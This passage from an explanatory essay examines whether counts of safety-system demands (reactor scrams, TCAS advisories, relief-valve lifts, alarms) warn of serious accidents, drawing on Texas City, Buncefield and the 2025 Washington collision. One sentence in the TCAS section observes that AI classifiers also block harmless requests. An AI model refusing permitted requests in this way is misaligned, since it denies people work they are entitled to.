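A reactor with four times today's average scram rate would still be rated green in about six years out of seven. If the NRC lowered the threshold, it would be reacting to only two or three scrams, and some of the 95 reactors would have that many by chance.

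The colours have almost stopped changing. King finds that the average number of indicators outside green each year was 86% lower in 2015 to 2024 than in the 15 years before. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category, which also reflects inspection findings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Plants have improved, but a limit based on late-1990s performance would produce fewer and fewer warnings in any case.

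It is harder to show that fewer scrams also mean fewer serious accidents. The Nuclear Energy Institute ran NRC models of six plant types with event rates and equipment data from before the mid-1990s reforms, then compared the results with those from current data. Calculated core damage frequency had fallen by a factor of 4.3 on average, and the drop in initiating events alone accounted for a factor of three. But these models multiply the frequency of upsets by the chance that the defences fail, so a lower scram rate necessarily lowers the calculated frequency of core damage. The calculation shows how much the improvement should matter if the models are right, but it cannot test the models themselves.

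King also reports that accident precursors have fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Precursors are events or equipment failures that the NRC calculates brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. This decline is somewhat better evidence, because precursors include failures found without a scram. It is not independent, though, because some precursors are themselves scrams and the NRC uses risk models to identify them.

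King used the falling scram counts to support a cut in inspections, and on 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for a smaller inspection programme. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in routine inspection at 38%, counting changes from 2025 and others proposed for security, and cites better industry performance among the reasons. The commissioners asked for an assessment of the combined effects, due in December 2028, and NRC staff may adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly.

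If inspection helped keep scrams rare, the total for all reactors should show this sooner than any single reactor's indicator. With an average of 45 scrams a year, chance alone would produce 60 or more in only about 2% of years. But one high year would not be conclusive. The total rose from 73 in 2002 to 113 in 2003, a jump that independent failures would rarely produce, then fell to 87 in 2004.

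## What do collision and terrain warnings measure in aviation?

Reactor scrams are now too rare to show which plants are getting worse, but aviation has many more demands to count. In 2008 and 2009, radars in five busy parts of the United States recorded 36,689 warnings in which a collision-avoidance system told pilots how to stay clear of another aircraft. But most of those aircraft were probably flying where they were supposed to.

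Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence against collisions with other aircraft. The earlier defences are controllers who keep aircraft apart, flight rules that assign different heights, and crews who watch for other traffic. TCAS instructions to pilots are called resolution advisories. Terrain-warning systems are a similar last defence against flying into the ground.

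### How TCAS triggers an advisory

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. Each reply contains the other aircraft's height, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. If they are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, that time is 30 seconds.

TCAS issues an advisory if that time and the predicted vertical gap are both below set limits. The time limit rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at cruising altitude. The vertical limit is 600 feet at altitudes up to 20,000 feet and 700 feet for most flights above that.

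The mildest advisories tell pilots to keep doing what they are doing, such as staying level. Others tell them to level off, or to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to avoid sending both aircraft the same way. Pilots should start to respond within five seconds, and should follow the advisory even if a controller has told them otherwise.

### How terrain warnings work

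The older ground proximity warning system (GPWS) uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. The system calculates how quickly that height is shrinking and compares the rate with limits that depend on the height and whether the aircraft is set up for landing. If the ground is approaching too fast, a recorded voice calls "pull up", and the crew applies full power and raises the nose. The altimeter cannot detect a steep mountain ahead, so the warning may come very late.

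The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) adds a GPS position and a stored map of the terrain. It projects the flight path forward and typically gives a caution about a minute before a possible impact, then a pull-up warning about 30 seconds before.

Public figures for terrain warnings are much scarcer than for collision advisories. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, collects incident reports from airlines. Its *EVAIR Bulletin No 22*, which covers 2015 to 2019, has categories for laser beams and drones but none for terrain warnings. Radar can't supply the missing figures, because transponders send collision advisories to the ground but not terrain warnings. A terrain warning stays in the aircraft's recorder unless the crew reports it or the airline checks the data, so the bulletins give no ratio of false to genuine warnings.

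That ratio could also change for reasons unrelated to how crews fly. In the same bulletin, reports of GPS outages rose from 0.07 per 10,000 flights in 2015 to 4.02 in 2019. During an outage, a warning system that depends on GPS may be unable to detect terrain ahead. A falsified GPS signal can also set off a pull-up warning over open sea.

### Pilot reports, radar and flight recorders

Airlines reported 0.50 collision advisories per 10,000 flights to EUROCONTROL in 2015, 0.55 in 2016 and 0.42 in 2019.

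Radar data capture more advisories, because when TCAS issues one, the aircraft's transponder includes it in its replies to ground radar. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used twelve months of these messages from the busy airspace of western and central Europe and found 1,256 initial advisories in 1,084 encounters, over more than nine million flight hours.

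They give no rate per flight, but their data allow a rough estimate. In a two-week sample, 122,068 airline flights averaged 1.9 hours in the monitored airspace. At that average, nine million hours is about 4.7 million flights, which gives about 2.3 encounters with an advisory per 10,000 flights, four to six times the reported rate. Some of the gap may be real, since the airline reports also cover quieter parts of Europe and some neighbouring regions.

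An older comparison suggests that a large part of the remaining shortfall may arise after pilots have filed their reports. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9* gives a rate for summer 2011 of about 3.8 advisories per 10,000 flights in the database of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, compared with about 0.65 in EUROCONTROL's own database for that year. Airlines gave IATA all their safety reports, but mainly sent EUROCONTROL the ones on which they wanted an answer from air traffic control. IATA's figures also covered the whole world and could count an event twice if two airlines reported it.

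The unreported advisories also differ systematically from the reported ones. Most advisories in pilot reports occurred during cruise, while most in the radar data occurred in the busy airspace around airports, so a safety team that relied on pilot reports could focus on the wrong airspace. EUROCONTROL also notes that pilots tend to report the more significant events.

Radar counts also need to be corrected for errors and duplicates. In 2011, 13 European radars recorded 27,156 advisory events, but 21,496 of them (79%) were erroneous messages, so the raw total mostly measured transponder faults. Many of the erroneous messages came from a small number of aircraft with faulty equipment. The remaining events still included duplicates, because up to seven radars could pick up the same event.

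Flight data recorders provide the most detail because they record both the advisory and the aircraft's movements afterwards. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance* recommends that airlines use this data to check whether the crew responded correctly and whether they filed a report. An airline can therefore measure its own reporting rate. But outsiders can rarely get this data, partly for commercial and legal reasons, so public research mostly uses radar.

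### Advisories between correctly separated aircraft

The count of 36,689 American advisories comes from *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011). MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysed the radar data for the US aviation regulator. The advisories occurred around Boston, Philadelphia, New York and Dallas, and in Southern California.

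Controllers in the United States keep two aircraft flying on instruments 1,000 feet apart vertically. An aircraft on instruments and one whose pilot is navigating by sight may pass 500 feet apart in good weather. Olszta and Olson measured the vertical gap at the closest point and found clusters at these two distances:

| What the aircraft were doing | About 500 feet apart | About 1,000 feet apart |
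|---|---|---|
| Both flying level | 51% | 0% |
| One levelling off | 14% | 5% |
| Both levelling off | 1% | 2% |
| Share of all advisories | 66% | 7% |

The 500-foot cases result from TCAS's settings. The rules allow two level aircraft to fly 500 feet apart vertically, but TCAS issues an advisory at any predicted vertical gap under 600 feet if the aircraft also pass close enough horizontally.

The 1,000-foot cases happen because TCAS has no data on when a pilot intends to level off. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards its assigned height of 12,000 feet, and another aircraft is level at 13,000. At 11,500 feet, the airliner would reach the other aircraft's height in 30 seconds if it kept climbing. It will level off 1,000 feet below, but TCAS projects its path in a straight line. These advisories cluster at particular points on arrival and departure routes, such as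 those around Los Angeles and Dallas.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, calls an advisory unnecessary if TCAS worked as specified but there was no risk of collision. This differs from a spurious trip caused by a faulty sensor, because the aircraft did meet the conditions for an advisory, which also cover some encounters with no risk of collision.

About 73% of the American advisories may fit this description. The evidence is strongest for the 51% in which both aircraft were flying level. In the other 22%, at least one aircraft levelled off during or just after the advisory, and some pilots may have done so in response to it. Olszta and Olson sorted the encounters automatically, without access to the pilots' clearances.

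EUROCONTROL, by contrast, classed the vast majority of reported advisories for 2008 to 2011 as useful. Airspace rules differ between the two continents, but selective reporting could also explain part of the difference. Pilots have less reason to report an advisory to stay level when they can clearly see the other aircraft.

Olszta and Olson argue against treating the unnecessary advisories as a fault. In 90% of the cases with both aircraft level and 500 feet apart, TCAS only told the pilots to stay level. The designers intended these advisories, because if one aircraft suddenly climbed or descended there would be very little time to react. I find this a convincing defence of the design, but it does not make the total number of advisories a good measure of how often separation fails.

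Suppose an area has 100 advisories a month, of which 73 come from normal spacing and 27 from something else. If the 27 double, the total rises by 27%. The total would rise by the same amount if normal-spacing advisories increased by 37%, perhaps because good weather brought out more private pilots. Sorting advisories by geometry would separate the two cases, much as engineers separate valve lifts from thin pipes in a Tier 3 total. Counts of blocked AI requests have the same problem, because classifiers also block harmless requests.

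Comparing regions is harder still because traffic patterns differ. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports one encounter per 61 flight hours in the United States, compared with one per 431 hours in European studies. An encounter means that two aircraft came near each other, whether or not TCAS issued an advisory. With about seven times as many encounters per hour, the United States could have a higher advisory rate than Europe even if its controllers were equally good.

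### Low altitude and changes in software

TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash and crews are busy with take-off or landing. A low count of advisories near a runway therefore does not show that aircraft there are well separated. The airliner and army helicopter that collided over Washington in January 2025 were at roughly 300 feet, below that limit.

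A terrain warning also takes priority over a collision advisory, so TCAS suppresses its own instructions while the terrain system's "pull up" warning is active.

Some aircraft cannot produce advisories at any height. In the two-week sample from Michalski and Drozdowski, TCAS was not operating on 1.4% of airline flights, and on another 0.6% it was in a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions. The count would include a close encounter with one of these flights only if the other aircraft produced an advisory.

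The advisory rate also depends on the software. If engineers reduced the vertical limit from 600 feet to 450, most advisories between level aircraft 500 feet apart would disappear. That would cut the American total by about half, without any change in traffic or controllers' work. Pilots would also lose the warning the designers wanted them to have.

Real changes in equipment have probably had smaller effects of this kind. EUROCONTROL suggests that the number of level-off advisories at high altitude fell because more aircraft had transponders that report height in steps of 25 feet. Many older transponders use steps of 100 feet, which makes it harder for TCAS to estimate how fast an aircraft is climbing or descending.

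A change of system is already under way. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists two that meet the European requirement, version 7.1 of TCAS II and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo. ACAS Xa replaces most of the fixed limits with tables that engineers calculate in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against the disruption of an unneeded alert. Two airliners on identical flights could therefore record different numbers of advisories if they carry different systems. Anyone tracking the rate over the coming years will need to know which system each aircraft has.

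### How often pilots follow the advisory

A relief valve releases pressure by itself, but TCAS relies on a pilot to follow its instructions. A logged advisory therefore shows only that TCAS issued an instruction.

Michalski and Drozdowski checked 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out a small group that they could not assess with radar data. Their first method followed industry guidance and compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS had specified. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots had complied in 38% of cases. Among advisories that lasted at least twelve seconds, pilots had complied in 55% of cases at twelve seconds.

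The first method's eight-second deadline is too short for some correct responses. Pilots have five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds at the expected acceleration to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who takes the full five seconds and then responds correctly would therefore miss the deadline by a tenth of a second. The second method accounts for this and gives 55% compliance at eight seconds and 54% at twelve. At eight seconds, another 31% of pilots were moving the right way, but too slowly or too late.

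Compliance was lower for climb and descend advisories, which require the largest change of course, and never exceeded 33% with either method. At eight seconds, the first method also classed more than 40% of responses to level-off advisories as movements in the wrong direction, though Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overcounts these.

Earlier radar figures look much better. For 2011, EUROCONTROL found that pilots achieved the requested vertical speed in 75% of advisories that stayed unchanged for at least ten seconds, and exceeded it in another 8%. When advisories changed sooner, pilots achieved it in only 31%. The studies used different samples and scoring rules, so the difference doesn't show that pilots got worse over the decade.

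Poor compliance with an advisory doesn't usually end in a collision, since many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. In the later study, the vertical gaps between aircraft were larger when pilots followed the advisory correctly, but there were too few very close encounters to measure the effect on collision risk.

Simulations give a better idea of how much TCAS reduces risk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calculates that, when the other aircraft has no TCAS, version 7.1 reduces the risk of a near collision to about 12% of what it would be without the system. That 12% corresponds roughly to the PFD in the accident formula. It is about twelve times the 0.01 assumed earlier for a good relief valve, and it depends on how the simulated pilots respond.

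A frequent error can be less dangerous than a rarer one. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) examined two problems with the previous software, version 7.0. Crews often moved the aircraft the wrong way after the instruction "adjust vertical speed", and TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an advisory in time, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. The study estimated that these problems together would cause one mid-air collision in Europe every three years. Figures in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) attribute only about a fifth of that risk to the wrong-way responses and the rest to the reversal problem. Version 7.1 addressed both problems and replaced "adjust vertical speed" with the simpler "level off".

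## Were earlier demands ignored before major accidents?

Investigators of major accidents often find that similar, smaller events came first. They found this after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England that December, and the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. Some of the earlier events were demands on a safety system, and others were faults in a safeguard or readings outside the normal range. In all three cases, somebody had recorded at least some of these events, but the records were scattered and incomplete.

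### Texas City: relief valves that worked

The Texas City explosion happened while operators were starting up a refinery unit. They pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a 170-foot distillation tower for several hours while none flowed out of the bottom. The tower overfilled, and its three relief valves opened and discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects emergency releases. The drum's stack had no flare and opened to the air, so flammable liquid shot out of the top. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

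The relief valves therefore responded to the demand, as they did at Kuraray's plant in 2018, and the danger came from where they discharged.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) uses control-room computer records to reconstruct the unit's 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the last one.

| What happened | Startups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge | 15 |
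| It stayed there for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure passed the alarm setting of 32 pounds per square inch (psi) | 14 |
| Pressure passed 40 psi | 9 |
| Level and pressure both stayed within limits | 1 |

Operators often overfilled the tower on purpose because a low level could damage the furnace. But the gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so they could not tell how much liquid the tower held once the level rose above that span. In the 19 startups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times.

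Most of these events were Tier 3 excursions rather than demands on the relief valves. The investigators found two earlier startups, both in 2003 or later, in which the pressure probably lifted the valves. The valves opened at 70 psi or more until 2003, when BP lowered the settings to about 40 psi because of corrosion. A startup that peaked at 45 psi would have been an excursion in 2001 but a demand in 2004, even if the operators had run it the same way.

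The blowdown drum had a worse history, with eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. In six, flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level, and in the other two the stack caught fire. Relief valves opened in response to an upset in only three of the eight. In two more, relief valves leaked, which is a fault in the safeguard. In another, an operator left a vent valve open for more than 20 hours.

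Every discharge was still a demand on the drum, and six times the drum failed to dispose of the vapour safely. The clouds met no source of ignition and so did not explode, which makes these six failures near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's sense.

The refinery investigated two of the eight as safety incidents and a third as an environmental incident. Three did not appear in any incident database. The 1994 safety investigation, when the oil company Amoco still owned the refinery, produced nine recommended actions. Two called for a review of the blowdown system, and the refinery never signed them off as complete.

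Even when events were recorded, the records were not always accurate. On 27 February 1994, relief valves on another tower opened five or six times over four hours, but the environmental log shows a single discharge of two or three minutes. For a discharge in March 2004, the unit's logbook shows a duration of twelve minutes, while the emissions record shows 3.35 minutes.

Managers had access to the computer records of the startups, but engineers and supervisors told the investigators that they did not know about the deviations. BP had a program that was meant to alert managers when a unit ran outside its limits, but nobody had activated its reporting feature. The program also had no upper limit for the level in this tower, so it would not have treated overfilling as a deviation.

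The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had to piece together the blowdown drum's history from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records, because no central database contained all eight incidents. The lack of a central record helps explain why nobody acted on the pattern, but some people at the refinery knew the design was a problem without needing a count. In the 15 years before the explosion, the refinery's owners had considered several proposals to replace stacks like this one and turned them down, mainly because of cost.

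### Buncefield: a sticking gauge and a disabled switch

At Buncefield, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. An automatic gauge measured the level and operated three alarms in the control room. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarm levels, was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the real level kept rising, so no alarm sounded. The independent switch also failed. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after six. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, probably in part because the explosion happened early on a Sunday.

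The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the two British regulators responsible for major accident hazards. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. Other times they called the maintenance contractor, who never found out why it kept sticking. The supervisors logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they occurred.

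A stuck gauge is not itself a demand on the high-level switch, since the tank may be half empty at the time, but it makes a demand more likely. Fourteen faults in 102 days is about 50 a year. If supervisors had caught 49 out of every 50 before the tank overfilled, the switch would still have faced about one demand a year.

The switch had a test lever, and a padlock had to hold the lever in the working position after each test. The manufacturer did not explain this to the installer or the site. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position after a test or could fall into it. Staff therefore had test results suggesting that the switch worked, even though testing could have disabled it.

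With the lever down, the switch's PFD was effectively 1, so at one demand a year the site could expect one overflow a year, compared with one every 100 years if the PFD were 0.01.

The eight supervisors also used the gauge's alarms as part of normal filling, each in their own way. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, less often let it reach the "high-high" alarm, and occasionally let it go higher. Storage space was short because the amount of fuel passing through the site had risen fourfold since the late 1960s.

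This makes the alarms hard to interpret as demands. If a supervisor plans to fill a tank until the alarm sounds, the alarm is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. Filling past the "high-high" alarm was a stronger sign of trouble, because only the independent switch remained above it. But the site had no guidance on when filling past that alarm was acceptable and no requirement to report it, so no reliable count exists.

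The only demand known to have reached the switch came on the night it failed. A count of such demands could have been zero the day before, even though the gauge stuck about once a week and the switch may not have worked for months. At this site, a complete fault log and someone who understood what the padlock was for would have been more useful than a demand count.

At least one supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. In 2004, management had already let the tank stay in use for nearly three months with a switch known to be broken. The COMAH Competent Authority attributes the lack of response partly to the shift system. Each shift got the gauge moving again, and nobody looked at how often this happened.

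### Washington: many databases and no common count

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route that passed under the approach to runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern bank would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. This helicopter was higher, and it collided at about 278 feet with an airliner approaching the runway. All 67 people on board the two aircraft were killed.

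The airliner's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but they were too low for TCAS to issue a resolution advisory. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collected the earlier warnings in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026):

| Events near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisories on airliners because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
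| Milder "traffic" alerts on airliners because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 |
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

The last two rows cover a period in which the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. An airliner and a helicopter came within the wider limits about once for every 62 take-offs or landings, and within the narrower limits about once for every 11,000.

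The 78 resolution advisories, between one and two a month, are the clearest demands on a safety system. The 15,214 encounters come from radar data, which do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye, and many of the encounters were therefore part of normal operations. The NTSB considers this practice a large part of the problem, because pilots can easily miss another aircraft at night or mistake one for another.

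Advisories were also missing where the risk was greatest. A programme that pools safety data for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines had noticed advisories near two bridges over the river. Closer to the airport, aircraft were too low to receive any. The milder alerts do occur at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for analysis.

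The FAA had the most data. One of its radar systems could have counted close encounters, but staff used it mainly to study air traffic efficiency. Another system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, reviewed the advisories on its own flights and had not identified a raised risk of collision, but it had no access to the FAA's radar data. The Army did not belong to the data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, and its near-miss system contained no reports from the Washington area. Yet on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights in 13 months had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

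Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had triggered advisories. One changed its procedures after finding out, which suggests that some others might have done the same if they had known.

The organisations also had no common definition of a close encounter. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) notes that the first estimates after the accident conflicted with later ones.

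The controllers in the airport's tower did recognise the danger. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA rejected this because it used that term for places on the ground.

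In its press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB says the FAA did not take timely action despite data showing repeated close encounters. Analysts produced the figure of 15,214 after the collision, so FAA managers could not have dismissed it beforehand. However, the FAA did turn down a specific warning from the people who worked there.

### What about the sites that had no accident?

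The histories of Texas City, Buncefield and Washington are not enough to show that ignored demands are a warning sign of disaster. That would also require knowing how many sites had a similar history and no accident. These three cases are well known, and investigators searched their records so thoroughly, because disaster followed.

Suppose there are 1,000 similar sites and ten of them have a major accident. Investigators find ignored warnings at nine of the ten. How much this says about the risk depends on the other 990 sites, which nobody investigated:

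| Accident-free sites that also ignored warnings | Accidents among sites that ignored warnings | Accidents among the other sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The ten accident reports would look the same whether sites that ignored warnings were about 74 times as likely as other sites to have an accident (first row) or no more likely (last row).

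The investigations contain a few comparisons, and some of them cast doubt on whether counts would have given a clear warning. From February 2020 to February 2025, flights near the Washington airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000, compared with 21.7 nationwide. The airport ranked 114th of 257. Whether the ranking starts from the highest or the lowest rate, more than 100 airports had a higher rate, and none of them had a disaster on this scale. An official who sent inspectors first to the airports with the highest rates would probably not have started with Washington.

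The comparison is not entirely fair, because the total includes advisories unrelated to helicopters and leaves out low-altitude encounters. A better test would compare close encounters between helicopters and airliners at each airport. The NTSB notes that the lack of a standard measure makes such comparisons difficult.

The last startup at Texas City was abnormal, but so were 17 of the 18 before it, which made another abnormal startup almost no evidence of a coming explosion. The liquid level rose higher on the day of the accident than in any of the earlier startups, so measuring how far it rose might have been more useful than counting startups with a high level. The refinery may still have been much more dangerous than others, but finding out would require startup records from refineries that did not explode.

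Collections of past failures cannot fill this gap. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a review of 900 case histories of malfunctioning distillation towers, in which half of the problems at the base of the tower involved a high liquid level. This shows that overfilling is a common way for towers to malfunction, but not how often operators overfill a tower without consequences. For Buncefield, the regulators give no figures on sticking gauges at other depots.

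Hindsight also affects which records look important. PSA Airlines had been watching the Washington airport, but mainly because of mistakes on the ground, such as aircraft entering a runway without permission. If two aircraft had collided on a runway, investigators would have found those reports and might well have called them ignored warnings. A busy airport or refinery produces so many records that almost any later accident there will resemble some of them.

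The histories also provide little evidence that demands were rising. Three of the eight blowdown incidents at Texas City happened in February 1994, and the other five were spread over the next ten years. An alarm triggered by an increase in the count would have gone off eleven years before the explosion and probably not again. For Washington, the main figures are averages over several years, so they don't show whether demands rose during that time. The clearest change is at Buncefield, where the gauge began to stick after maintenance in August 2005, but that was a fault, not a demand.

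The cases support some narrower conclusions without the missing number. The Texas City plant released flammable clouds near the ground six times in about ten years without an explosion, so a harmless outcome is poor evidence that a design is safe. In all three places, information about a fault that contributed to the accident was available well beforehand.

Those faults needed repair regardless of any statistics. A stack that releases flammable vapour near workers is dangerous no matter how many other refineries have one, and a helicopter route 75 feet below an approach path is dangerous too. Properly investigating a single event can reveal such a defect even if the number of events does not help predict accidents.

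But a regulator with hundreds of sites and a limited number of inspectors needs comparable records from sites with and without accidents to decide where to look first. After the Washington collision, the FAA reviewed helicopter routes at other US airports and found hazards there too. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let analysts compare Washington with airports that had no collision.

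## Do demand counts predict serious accidents?

A database of close encounters will help the FAA choose airports to inspect only if airports with more close encounters are also more likely to have a collision. The process industry assumes something similar when it draws its four tiers as a pyramid, with a few serious releases at the top and many demands, small leaks and management weaknesses below. The idea is that the small events share causes with the large ones, so a plant that watches the lower tiers will get a warning. CCPS tells companies that near-miss data can help them predict more serious incidents. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), an article from CCPS's parent body, AIChE, says that a good set of indicators "will serve as your crystal ball".

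### What the pyramid assumes

The pyramid comes from research on workplace injuries. According to *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024), Heinrich, and later Bird and Germain, looked for statistical links between near misses or dangerous behaviour and major injuries, and API applied the model to process safety in 2010.

The pyramid's shape is weak evidence that demand counts predict serious accidents. A relief valve that fails on one demand in 100 will face about 100 demands for every accident, so any safety system that mostly works produces a broad base of demands and a narrow top of accidents. Demand counts give warning only if they rise and fall with accident counts, and sometimes they won't. For example, a corroding valve makes accidents more frequent without increasing the number of demands.

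A rising count is a useful warning only if the small events share causes with the serious accident, people report a steady proportion of them, and there are enough of them to show a change.

In offshore drilling, small events can have different causes from serious accidents. Hopkins's *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling* examines possible warning signs of a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well. He wrote it for the CSB's inquiry into the 2010 Macondo blowout, which destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. Gas often seeps out of a well as the crew drills through shale, and a witness from the rig said the gas alerts were so frequent that he had stopped hearing them. But this gas isn't a precursor to a blowout, so reducing it would not necessarily make a blowout less likely. Nor would reducing oil spills on rigs, since most come from burst hydraulic hoses.

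A kick is a much better candidate predictor because it is the step immediately before a blowout. A demand on a relief valve is similarly close to an accident, so demand counts are more promising predictors than the mixed Tier 3 total. But a count of valve lifts doesn't measure the risk that a corroded pipe will split at normal pressure.

### What researchers have tested

Mazri writes that nobody has proved a linear relationship between the levels of the pyramid in process safety. He also thinks the idea of such a relationship may be intuitively wrong, because the chain of events behind a major accident is complex and small changes in it can greatly alter the outcome.

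Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, reviewed scientific and professional publications and compared the indicators in them with the main theories of major accidents. They found little published empirical research and judged that most published indicators were not "solid" enough. They also concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a logical connection between leading and lagging indicators, which should exist if the leading ones really lead.

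These reviews report that evidence is missing, which is weaker than finding that demand counts fail to predict accidents. The NRC's test on 17 reactors doesn't supply that evidence, because it compared indicators with managers' opinions of the plants.

At a hearing in 2012, CSB staff said they wanted to use the data being collected under RP 754 to learn which indicators actually predicted accidents. They said this would be hard for Tier 3 because the standard doesn't define Tier 3 events uniformly or provide a way to convert them to rates. The same score could therefore mean good performance at one site and mediocre performance at another.

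Even if Tier 3 counts are strongly linked to Tier 1 events, they might not predict disasters. Tier 1 includes a fire that does $100,000 of damage, and a count that predicts such fires could still be a poor predictor of explosions like the one at Texas City.

### Estimating risk from alarm logs

Oktem, Seider and colleagues (2013) work around the shortage of accident data by using the alarms and shutdowns that a plant's computers record automatically. They divide the range of each process variable, such as a temperature or pressure, into coloured belts. Green is normal operation. Yellow begins at the high alarm, orange at a second, more urgent alarm, and red at the point where the emergency shutdown should act. If the shutdown fails in the red belt, they count this as an accident.

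Each excursion therefore leaves a record of how far the variable went and which safeguard brought it back. In *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*, Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012) applied the method to a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The unit produced about a million such records in several months.

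The group then used Bayesian statistics, starting with an estimate of how often each safeguard fails and revising it as they counted successes and failures. Emergency shutdown systems rarely have to act and fail even more rarely, so the log contains almost no direct evidence of how often they fail. Pariyani and colleagues therefore used copulas, mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. If the researchers assume that two safeguards tend to be reliable or unreliable together, plentiful data on one can change the estimate for the other.

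In Pariyani, Seider and colleagues' *Incidents Investigation and Dynamic Analysis of Large Alarm Databases in Chemical Plants*, the method helped identify variables that were hard to control and ways to improve the alarms. But a million excursions that ended safely cannot confirm an estimate of how often one will end in an explosion. That estimate depends on the assumed link between safeguards, and a few months of data from one unit are far too little to check it. A summary of the group's research grant on the website Grantome lists further testing as future work. Two of the four researchers also belonged to a company, Near-Miss Management, which may have given them a commercial interest in the method.

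Norway's offshore regulator collects records from its whole industry. Its risk level project (RNNP) combines statistical, engineering and human factors models to follow near misses and similar events, according to CSB staff. Companies must report events such as gas leaks, kicks, ships on a collision course with a platform, and structural damage. The regulator therefore has far more events than one platform could supply, all reported under the same rules, and can follow trends in the steps that come before a disaster. To test whether those trends predict disasters, it would also need enough disasters to compare them with.

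### Hopkins on leading and lagging indicators

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, thinks the debate over leading and lagging indicators is mostly a distraction. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), he shows that two influential documents, the independent panel's report on Texas City and HSE's guide, used the labels inconsistently. The HSE guide defines a fault found during a routine check as leading but gives an alarm that fails during testing as an example of a lagging indicator.

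Hopkins proposes asking whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If a site has one release this year and two the next, the increase may be due to chance. A site that averages one release a year will have two or more in about 26% of years. If releases go from 100 to 200, chance is not a credible explanation.

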